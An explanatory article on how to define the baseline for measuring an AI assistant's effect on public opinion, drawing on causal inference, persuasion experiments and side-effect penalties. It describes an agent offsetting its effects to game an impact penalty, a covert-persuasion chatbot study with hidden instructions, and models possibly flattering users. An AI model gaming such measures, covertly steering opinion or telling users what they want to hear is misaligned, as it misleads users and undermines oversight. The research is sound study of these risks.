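# Counterfactual baselines: how much of a change in public opinion did one AI assistant cause?

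## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A counterfactual baseline is a description of how things would have stood if some event had not happened. Anyone who credits a change to a cause needs one, because the size of an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. AI assistants are chat programs, built on large language models, that people consult for answers, drafts and advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a range of laboratory studies have found measurable changes in people's beliefs after they interact with AI systems, which often persuade at least as well as non-expert humans. A government, or the company that makes an assistant, might therefore want to limit how far that assistant moves the opinions of a whole country. To apply the limit, somebody would have to estimate what the country would have thought without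 the assistant, which nobody can observe.

Suppose 50% of adults support a carbon tax in January, when a company launches an assistant, and 54% support it in December. Suppose also that support was already rising and would have reached 53% by December without the launch. The assistant's effect is then 54 − 53 = 1 point, and other causes account for the remaining 3 points of the 4-point rise. If support would instead have reached 56% without the launch, the assistant's effect is −2 points, even though support rose over the year. And if support was 50% in both months but would have fallen to 45% without the launch, the assistant raised it by 5 points while the polls showed no change.

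### A limit on the collective effect

A *collective-effect constraint* is a requirement that an AI system change some summary of a population's opinions by no more than a stated amount. With average opinion as the summary, the constraint is

$$\left|\,\bar{Y}(\text{with}) - \bar{Y}(\text{base})\,\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

$Y$ is an opinion expressed as a number: 1 for support and 0 for opposition in a yes/no poll, or a position from 1 to 7 in a survey that allows degrees. The bar denotes the average over the population, so on a yes/no question $\bar{Y}$ is the share in support. "With" refers to the actual world, where people have the assistant. "Base" refers to the *baseline*, the specified alternative world used for comparison. The vertical strokes discard the sign, so a 2-point push against the tax counts the same as a 2-point push for it. The tolerance, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the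 largest shift the rule allows. Whoever writes the rule has to choose it, because no statistical method supplies it.

The difference between the strokes is the assistant's *total effect*, including any effect that users pass on to people who never open the assistant. With a tolerance of 2 points, the assistant in the first version of the carbon-tax case complies, though someone who looked only at the two polls would conclude that it didn't. The word "base" still leaves a choice to make, because a world where the company never launched may differ from one where its users went to a rival.

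Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, define the same kind of difference for a model social network in which an AI system alters the opinions that users convey to one another. They subtract the average opinion the network settles at without the AI from the average it settles at with the AI. They can calculate both averages from the model's equations, but researchers studying a real country can observe only the average with the assistant.

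### Potential outcomes

Statisticians treat the missing average as a *potential outcome*, the opinion a person or population would hold under a given arrangement, whether or not that arrangement came about. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) traces the idea to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on randomized experiments, which Donald Rubin extended in 1974 to studies without randomization. Each person $i$ has an opinion $Y_i(1)$ if they use the assistant and an opinion $Y_i(0)$ if they do not, and the effect on that person is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe both values for the same person at the same time, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference.

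Take five imaginary people who rate the carbon tax from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly for).

| Person | Without the assistant, $Y(0)$ | With the assistant, $Y(1)$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Chen | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Dina | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Emil | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |

No real researcher could fill in every cell. If Ada, Ben and Dina choose to use the assistant and the other two do not, a researcher sees 7, 3 and 4 among the users and 5 and 6 among the non-users. The users average 4.7 and the non-users 5.5, so the assistant appears to lower support by 0.8, when it actually raises support by 0.6. The error arises because the people who chose the assistant were already less keen on the tax. Random assignment removes this error. If a coin flip decides who gets the assistant, the two groups are alike on average, and with enough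 people the difference between their averages approaches the true average effect. This holds as long as one person's opinion does not depend on whether other people use the assistant. Statisticians call such dependence *interference*.

A population also has potential outcomes, $\bar{Y}(\text{with})$ and $\bar{Y}(\text{base})$, but a coin toss is much less help in comparing them. An experimenter can toss a coin for each of ten thousand people, but the country went through December only once, with the assistant, and there is no second copy without it to compare.

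### What an average leaves out

In the table the average effect is positive although only one person in five moved towards the tax. An average can be positive even when most people don't move in that direction, and an exercise in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) has students construct such a case. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure in which opposite movements don't cancel. It defines a firm's performative power as the average distance by which its action moves each person, using whichever available action moves people most. For the five people the average distance is (5 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 1.4, more than twice the shift in the average. If an assistant pushed half a country up by a point and the other half down by a point, it would move everybody but still satisfy any limit on the change in the mean, because the mean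 would stay the same.

Spread can also change while the mean stays put. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) codes each participant's answer as −1, 0 or 1 and measures polarization by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

$$P_z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2 .$$

Ten people who all sit at 0 have the same mean opinion as five at −1 and five at +1, but the variance is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. A rule-maker who cares about polarization can use variances instead of averages in the constraint, or compare particular points of the distribution in the two worlds, such as the 10th percentile. Either way, the survey has to allow degrees of opinion, because the variance on a yes/no question is always $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share in support, and so adds no information beyond $p$ itself.

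### Estimand, identification, estimate

Two people who disagree about whether the assistant moved opinion by 1 point may differ on which quantity they want to estimate, whether any data could reveal it, or whether a particular study calculated it correctly.

The *estimand* is the exact quantity a study aims to find. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should state it precisely, in terms that exist outside any statistical model. For the carbon tax, it might be the difference between average support among all adult residents on 31 December and what that average would have been if the company had never released the assistant. Changing "all adult residents" to "users", or December to March, would change the estimand.

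The answer also depends on whether the question is about the effect expected beforehand or the effect given what actually happened. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Before the flip, heads and tails were equally good guesses, so the expected effect of choosing heads over tails was zero. Given that the coin landed tails, choosing tails would have won you $10,000. A rule about what this assistant did to this country last year also concerns an effect after the fact. Wang and colleagues warn that answering such questions typically requires stronger assumptions, often ones that no data can test.

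An estimand is *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind, with the stated assumptions, would fix it to a single value. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) gives a definition that works as a test: an estimand is identified if it has the same value in every possible state of the world that agrees with the data. Suppose perfect polls of every adult show 50% support in January and 54% in December. These results are equally compatible with a baseline of 53%, 48% or 60%, so the effect is not identified, and more polling would not help. If we assume that support would have risen by exactly 3 points without the assistant, the effect is identified as 1 point. If we assume only that support would have ended between 52% and 55%, the effect lies between −1 and +2 points, a range that Basse and Bojinov call the identification region. That range is enough to establish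 compliance with a rule that has a tolerance of 2 points.

The *estimate* is the number a study produces from its finite data. More data make the estimate less variable, but they can't determine the estimand if the assumptions allow more than one value for it.

### Reading the numbers

A rise from 50% to 54% is a rise of 4 *percentage points*, or 8 percent, because 4 is 8 percent of 50. Opinion research mostly uses points.

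Scales differ from study to study, so researchers often divide an effect by the *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance, which measures how far people typically lie from the average. For a difference between two groups, the result is called Cohen's $d$. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans. Some talked for seven minutes with a chatbot that asked reflective questions about a policy, while a control arm watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three. Discussion quality was higher in the chatbot arm by $d$ = 0.31, which the researchers translate as 61.8% of chatbot groups scoring above the median control group. With no effect, the figure would be about 50%. A 1-point effect on a yes/no question could decide a close referendum, but it is only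 $d$ = 0.02, tiny by laboratory standards, because the standard deviation near an even split is about 50 points.

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would capture the true value 95% of the time. A random poll of 1,000 people that finds 54% support has an interval from about 51% to 57%. The difference between two such polls is less certain, so a measured rise of 4 points has an interval from about −0.4 to 8.4 points. A simple experiment on a yes/no question would need about 77,000 people in each of its two groups to estimate a 1-point effect to within half a point either way.

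### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, use a one-line model to separate natural change from the effect of an intervention. Their subject is public attention to news events on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, and what official announcements do to it. The fall in attention to event $i$ over a fixed period is

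$$\Delta h_i = \alpha b_i + \beta a_i .$$

Here $b_i$ describes the state of the event itself, and $\alpha$ sets how fast attention fades from that state. The variable $a_i$ is 1 if officials make an announcement and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the extra fall that the announcement causes. If $\alpha$ = 0.5, $b_i$ = 60 and $\beta$ = 10, attention falls by 30 + 10 = 40 after an announcement. Someone who only compares attention before and after would attribute all 40 to the announcement, which is four times its effect.

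Comparing events that had announcements with events that had none is better, but still gives the wrong answer if the two groups differ. Officials tend to speak when attention is near its peak and about to decline anyway. If $b$ averages 60 among events with announcements and 40 among the others, the gap between the two groups is 10 + 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 20, double the true effect. The natural decline cancels, leaving $\beta$, only when both groups have the same average $b$, as they would on average if a coin flip decided which events got an announcement. The same error can arise when a company launches an assistant in the middle of an election campaign, when opinions are changing anyway.

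The model can also be used to calculate how much attention would have changed in a single event without the announcement. Subtracting $\beta$ from the observed fall of 40 and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $b_i = 60$. Setting $a_i$ to 0 then gives a fall of 30. This calculation requires a value for $\beta$, so it cannot be used to find $\beta$.

Ren and colleagues note that real events are neither linear nor one-dimensional, so for these they train a neural network to project each event with and without the intervention. Across 34 events with official announcements, the projected effect on attention is an *increase* of 0.53 on their normalized scale, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 1.32. The interval includes zero, so even the direction is uncertain. It accounts only for chance in which events entered the sample, not for any error in the network's projections of how events run without an announcement.

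In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a control group exposes the same problem. Participants in the chatbot arm shifted their stance on the policy by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale over the session, counting moves in either direction. Participants in the control arm, who watched the video, shifted by 0.79, and the direction of movement did not differ between the arms either. Without the control arm, the 0.73-point shift could easily have been reported as the chatbot's effect.

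The chatbot did affect when people shifted. Right after the conversation, before any group discussion, its users had shifted by 0.42 points, against 0.24 for the video-watchers. The discussion then moved the video-watchers more. A study that ended before the discussion would therefore have found an effect on how far people moved that was no longer detectable by the end of the session. The comparison group also watched a video and then argued about the policy with two strangers, which most people without an assistant would not do.

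## What "without the assistant" could mean

"The world without the assistant" can describe several worlds. They barely differ if the assistant launched last month, but they can differ greatly after years of use, because by then the assistant has changed other things that shape opinion, such as what people read and whom they follow.

Suppose a company launched an assistant five years ago, when 50% of adults supported a carbon tax. Users asked it what to read, and many followed the newsletters and commentators it recommended, most of which favoured the tax. Support is now 58%. The table compares that figure with six baselines, whose numbers are also invented.

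| Baseline | The alternative world | Support there | Actual minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at launch | Opinions stay as they were on launch day | 50% | +8 |
| Never launched | The company never releases the assistant, and people do whatever they would have done instead | 53% | +5 |
| Switched off today | The assistant disappears now, and pollsters return in three months | 56.8% | +1.2 |
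| Replaced | Everyone who used the assistant used one named rival, or a search engine, for the same five years | 56% | +2 |
| Neutral version | The same assistant runs for five years but recommends a balanced set of sources | 54% | +4 |
| Acceptable change | Opinion ends up where a process that the rule-maker considers legitimate would have taken it | 60% | −2 |

Although the assistant's behaviour is the same in every row, it complies with a rule with a tolerance of 2 points only if the baseline is "switched off today", "replaced" or "acceptable change". It breaks the rule under the other three baselines.

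A baseline that freezes opinions at their launch-day level is easy to measure, since a poll on that day is enough. But the company would also be held responsible for the 3 points that came from other causes, such as hot summers. Comparing against a world where the assistant never launched excludes this drift, which researchers on recommender systems call natural preference shifts. This comparison is harder because it requires estimating what would have happened over those five years, including how many users would have found another assistant.

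### Effects that outlast their cause

The gap between "never launched" and "switched off today" comes from the newsletters. Say that 1 of the assistant's 5 points lasts only while people keep using it, and that the other 4 come from the sources it led them to. If the company switches the assistant off, the 1 point goes at once, but people keep their subscriptions and cancel only about 2% of them each month. If the influence of the newsletters shrinks in proportion, support after $m$ months is lower than it would have been by

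$$1 + 4\,(1 - 0.98^{m}).$$

That is 1.2 points after three months and 3.8 points after five years. A regulator who ordered a three-month shutdown and watched the polls would find a change of 1.2 points, less than a quarter of the change the assistant had caused. The gap would be wider if people kept the opinions after they cancelled the newsletters.

A field experiment on X (formerly Twitter) found an asymmetry of this kind, though it studied the algorithm that selects and orders the posts in each user's feed, not an AI assistant. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, the default, and a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Of the American users who entered the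 study, 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% on the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The design contains two experiments because people started on different feeds. The first took the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed and compared those who stayed on it with those who had to switch the algorithm on. The second took the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed and compared those who stayed on it with those who had to switch the algorithm off. The differences below are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for switching on.

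| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president Zelensky positively | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

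None of the differences in the last column is distinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison had three times as many people as the switching-on comparison, so a small sample doesn't explain this. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction. Switching it off moved them 0.02 in the same direction, and the published P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. If switching it off had fully reversed the effect, the result would have been −0.12, well outside that range.

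The accounts people followed partly explain the difference. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Posts by political activists were 27% more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, conservative posts were 20% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. Those follows persisted, so the activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on.

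Persistence is a good explanation of these results, but the experiment did not test it directly. That would have required switching the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. The two comparisons involved different kinds of people, and those who had opted for the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and the asymmetry remained. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

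Switching the algorithm on for some users also doesn't quite measure the difference between having it and never having launched it. The experiment lasted only seven weeks, and some people on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic default before opting out. Everyone else on X also kept the algorithm, so the experiment could not show how the whole platform would have looked without it.

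### The earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiment on feed algorithms before the X study was *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). It moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

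The experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it, so it estimates the algorithm's effect against "switched off today". Many people took the result as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political opinion, but it is compatible with a large effect against "never launched" if the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. The X study makes that possibility more credible but doesn't establish it for Meta's platforms, which had a different owner and different content. The two studies agree on one important outcome, affective polarization (how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other), which did not change on X in either direction.

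The length of the experiment also matters, because a trial of a few weeks can't rule out small effects that add up over years. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect of changing Facebook's feed on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations over a month and a half, compared with a nationwide increase of 1.1 standard deviations. If an effect just below that limit recurred every six weeks and never faded, the total would reach 1.1 in less than five years. Nobody has shown that such effects add up, and the institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media contributed much to polarization.

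The Meta experiment also had a problem with the *with*-algorithm side of its comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. A considerable part of the reported gap may therefore be due to the temporary changes. AI companies also update their assistants often, so an effect measured in March may come from a version that no longer exists in June. A rule needs to specify the assistant's version as well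 as the baseline.

### A substitute or a neutral version

Most people who lost their assistant would look things up some other way, which economists call substitution. The "replaced" baseline specifies what they would use instead. An experiment in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) fits this baseline, with Wikipedia as the substitute. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. One group read summaries from Wikipedia. A second read summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two other groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually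 accurate.

Afterwards the participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, readers of the default summaries 3.57, readers of the liberal ones 3.67 and readers of the conservative ones 3.36. So reading GPT-4o's default summaries instead of Wikipedia moved opinion 0.10 points in the liberal direction ($d$ = 0.14).

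This is a modest effect under favourable conditions. The researchers chose obscure events, and Karell told PsyPost that famous ones such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). The study also had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show whether Wikipedia itself moved opinion. The results would look the same if Wikipedia had moved readers 0.10 points in the conservative direction and GPT-4o had not moved them.

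The four averages also show how hard it is to define a neutral version, because the same readers and answers give different estimates depending on which text is treated as neutral. Measured against Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinion by +0.10. The estimate is about +0.06 against the midpoint between the liberal and conservative framings, +0.21 against the conservative framing, and −0.10 against the liberal framing.

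Experimenters can avoid having to define a "neutral" system by comparing two specified versions of one. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did this on X with 1,256 users over ten days of the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, and moved them up or down in users' feeds. The amount of hostile material affected how users felt about the other party, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no such effect from switching X's whole algorithm on or off. This kind of comparison is well suited to judging a particular design choice, but it can't measure influences that both versions share, such as the habit of asking a machine at all.

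### Opinion change that people would accept

For the remaining baseline, the rule-maker picks a way of changing minds that seems legitimate and compares the assistant's influence with that, without trying to work out what the public would otherwise have thought. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The change between the two polls indicates how people's views would shift if they had time to consider the issue properly.

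The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

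On a scale from 0 to 10, people who discussed a topic moved an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift the same way as in the deliberative polls (p = 0.02 for the political questions and p = 0.01 for those about chatbots). The people who talked about travel showed no sign of this relationship.

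But the spread of opinion narrowed in the deliberative polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13, and widened after the chatbot conversations, where it grew by about 0.1. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change detectably with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may tell users what they want to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do. These models would pass a rule based only on average opinion but might fail one that also included spread.

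In the carbon-tax example, suppose a deliberative poll had moved support from 53% to 60%. The assistant's 5-point effect, measured against "never launched", would then look like most of what careful discussion achieves, and a rule-maker might not want to forbid it. But this standard depends on the quality of the polls. Experts choose the briefing materials, and polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. An assistant may also have better information than the poll's participants had, in which case it would be wrong to penalize it for leading people to different conclusions. For reasons like these, the researchers advise against training models to match the polls.

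The same experiment shows a weakness in the "replaced" baseline. The six models had very similar effects on people's views, with no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. If every assistant shifts opinion in the same way, each has almost no effect relative to its rivals. All of them could then pass a rule that uses a rival as the baseline, even if together they shifted national opinion.

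### Baselines in research on AI side effects

AI safety researchers faced the same choice when they tried to stop artificial agents from doing needless damage. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. If the reward covers only the task, the program may knock over a vase that stands in its way. The remedy in Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, is to subtract a penalty for changing the environment, so that at each step the agent receives

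$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results. The baseline state is $s'_{t+1}$, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For an assistant, the state would include public opinion. The researchers tried three baselines in small simulated grid worlds.

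The *starting-state* baseline compares the current world with the world as the agent first found it. For public opinion, that means comparing current opinions with those at launch. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. The customer eating the sushi would be an irreversible change, and under two of the three distance measures the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. An assistant trained to keep support for the carbon tax at 50% would have a similar reason to argue people out of opinions they had formed because of a hot summer. This is the worst of the three baselines for opinions because it rewards the steering that a limit should prevent.

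The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, which is close to "never launched". With this baseline, the customer gets the sushi. But in another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so under several of the distance measures the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Suppose a user asks how the tax would affect heating bills, gets an accurate answer and comes to favour the tax. An assistant with this penalty could answer the question and then persuade the user back to their earlier view. If the penalty counts only average opinion, the assistant could also push a different user against the tax.

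Offsetting is sometimes desirable. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish undoing the purpose of a task from undoing its by-products. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again. Likewise, an assistant that has sent its users to one-sided newsletters might reasonably suggest some with other views. None of the baselines they examined lets an agent undo by-products while preventing it from undoing the task's purpose.

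The third option, *stepwise inaction*, compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, so everything it did earlier is part of the baseline. In the test, this baseline removed the incentive to put the vase back, whichever distance measure was used. For opinions, though, it has a more extreme version of the weakness of "switched off today". An assistant that moves support by 5 points over five years in equal daily steps moves it by less than 0.003 points a day, and a limit applied separately to each day's change would never catch it.

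To capture delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate the future from both states, with the agent doing nothing from then on. An assistant would then be penalized for a newsletter's expected influence when it recommended the newsletter. This requires a good forecast. It also leaves a problem that *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's forum name) illustrates with a car. When the agent accelerates, it is penalized for the predicted collision with a pedestrian further along the road. From then on the collision is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by braking and may even be penalized for it. In the same way, an assistant that had already been penalized for a one-sided recommendation would have no reason to correct it later.

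"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing differs from one that was never deployed, because its presence alone can influence its surroundings. For example, if an assistant declines every question about the carbon tax, some users may take its refusals as a hint that the subject is improper. Inaction can also do harm. A self-driving car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash. If millions of people relied on an assistant for voting information, its sudden silence on the eve of an election would be a large intervention.

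### Is the choice of baseline a factual or a value judgement?

In the comments under Vika's post, a reader called adamShimi asked whether a measure of impact should also judge the baseline. If the default outcome is a dead pedestrian, the agent ought to depart from it, so why should that count against the agent? Vika replied that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the measure can filter out effects the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would require people's judgements for each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid.

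The disagreement matters for opinions whenever the default is bad. Suppose 30% of adults would have believed a false rumour that the carbon tax bans gas heating, but only 20% do because the assistant corrected the others. Measured against the "never launched" baseline, this is a 10-point change and breaks any strict limit. On Vika's view, that measurement is right, and whether the change is objectionable should be handled separately, in the measure of distance. That is sensible, but it still requires a value judgement somewhere. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It would favour a small amount of poison over a large amount of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a rule that counts only percentage points would treat correcting a rumour as just as bad as spreading one.

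Vika's answer is most convincing where there is a single default, as in the simulated worlds, whose designers included an action that does nothing. The carbon-tax example has several defaults, including "never launched" and "switched off today". Once either of these is defined precisely, the level of support in that world is a matter of fact, even if nobody can find it out. A company that reports an effect of 1.2 points and a critic who reports 5 could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about which default to use. The critic's figure is the relevant one for deciding how much the company has changed public opinion since the launch, and the company's is the relevant one for deciding whether a shutdown would change much by the spring.

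The definitions of "neutral version" and "acceptable change" depend on values, since somebody has to decide which sources are balanced or which process is legitimate. Freezing opinions at launch requires only a poll and no such decision, but a rule-maker who adopts this baseline treats the opinions of one day as the ones worth keeping.

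## What experiments on individual users measure

Researchers can randomly assign people to use one version of an assistant, another version, or none, although they can't observe the same country under each condition. Most experiments on political persuasion by AI consist of a single conversation inside a survey, in which researchers instruct a chatbot to change the participant's mind. These conversations change opinions a good deal. How far the results apply to an assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets depends on how often it has an opportunity to persuade them.

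### One persuasive conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 moved people 8.6 points towards the position it argued for, and a version from March 2025 moved them 11.8 points. These are points on a scale of agreement, so an 11.8-point effect doesn't mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

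In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of two candidates before three national elections. Participants then said how they would vote if the election took place that day.

| Election | Candidate | Increase in the candidate's share, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 (1.8 to 4.4) |
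| | Trump | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) |
| | Poilievre | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| | Nawrocki | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

Each figure is the difference between people whose chatbot argued for the candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the opponent. It therefore combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing sides, and the effect of one partisan chatbot compared with a neutral one would probably be smaller. In Canada, for instance, Carney's share rose by 5.0 points during the conversations that favoured him, compared with the 8.4-point gap in the table. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results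 may not carry over to real campaigns.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion that had to fit into whatever people already wanted to talk about. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and image generation, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms for eight weeks, from August to late September 2026.

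| Arm | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Covert | 1,422 | Argues against the user's view of basic income when an opening arises | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argues against the user's view of basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose this topic because few Americans have firm views about it and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about jobs, money or automation. The covert assistant had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, and to leave it out if nothing in the conversation led to it. Participants in every arm earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

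The final survey measured attitudes with three questions, before and after the embedded conversation. Until that conversation, the overt and control arms had used the same assistant, so the researchers could pool them for comparison with the covert arm. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the assistant argued for, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.069. This was statistically significant on the preregistered test (p = 0.025), which was one-sided, meaning it tested only for an effect in the intended direction. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much.

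One of the questions was about payments of $1,500 a month. If that were a ballot proposal and only people who expressed support voted for it, covert persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (−1.6 to 3.7), and the overt conversation would have changed it by 21 points (17 to 25).

Estimates of the effect from seven weekly surveys during the experiment ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations. None was distinguishable from zero, and they showed no clear growth over time. This counts against a large effect that builds up week by week, but it doesn't exclude a slow one, because each weekly estimate had a margin of error of nearly 0.04, more than the entire effect in the final survey.

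### Why the covert assistant changed so little

Velez and colleagues explain the result with a two-step account of persuasion, for which they cite a 2026 framework by Chen, Kalla and colleagues for assessing the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. People have to receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment guarantees that they receive it, whereas the covert assistant had trouble with both steps.

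After five weeks, only a third of the covert arm had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then gave all three arms an economic news story in their daily digest and suggested topics about money and the economy. That raised the share to 60% by the end, but only 44% of the covert arm had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people who did receive an argument should have moved about as far as those in the overt conversation. To check, the researchers estimated a *complier effect*, the average effect on people who receive the argument if they are in the covert arm but not otherwise. Among those who took the final survey, being in the covert arm raised the share who received an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives

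$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 ,$$

or 0.068 standard deviations before rounding (0.000 to 0.136). This is less than a fifth of the overt effect, so most of the gap remains.

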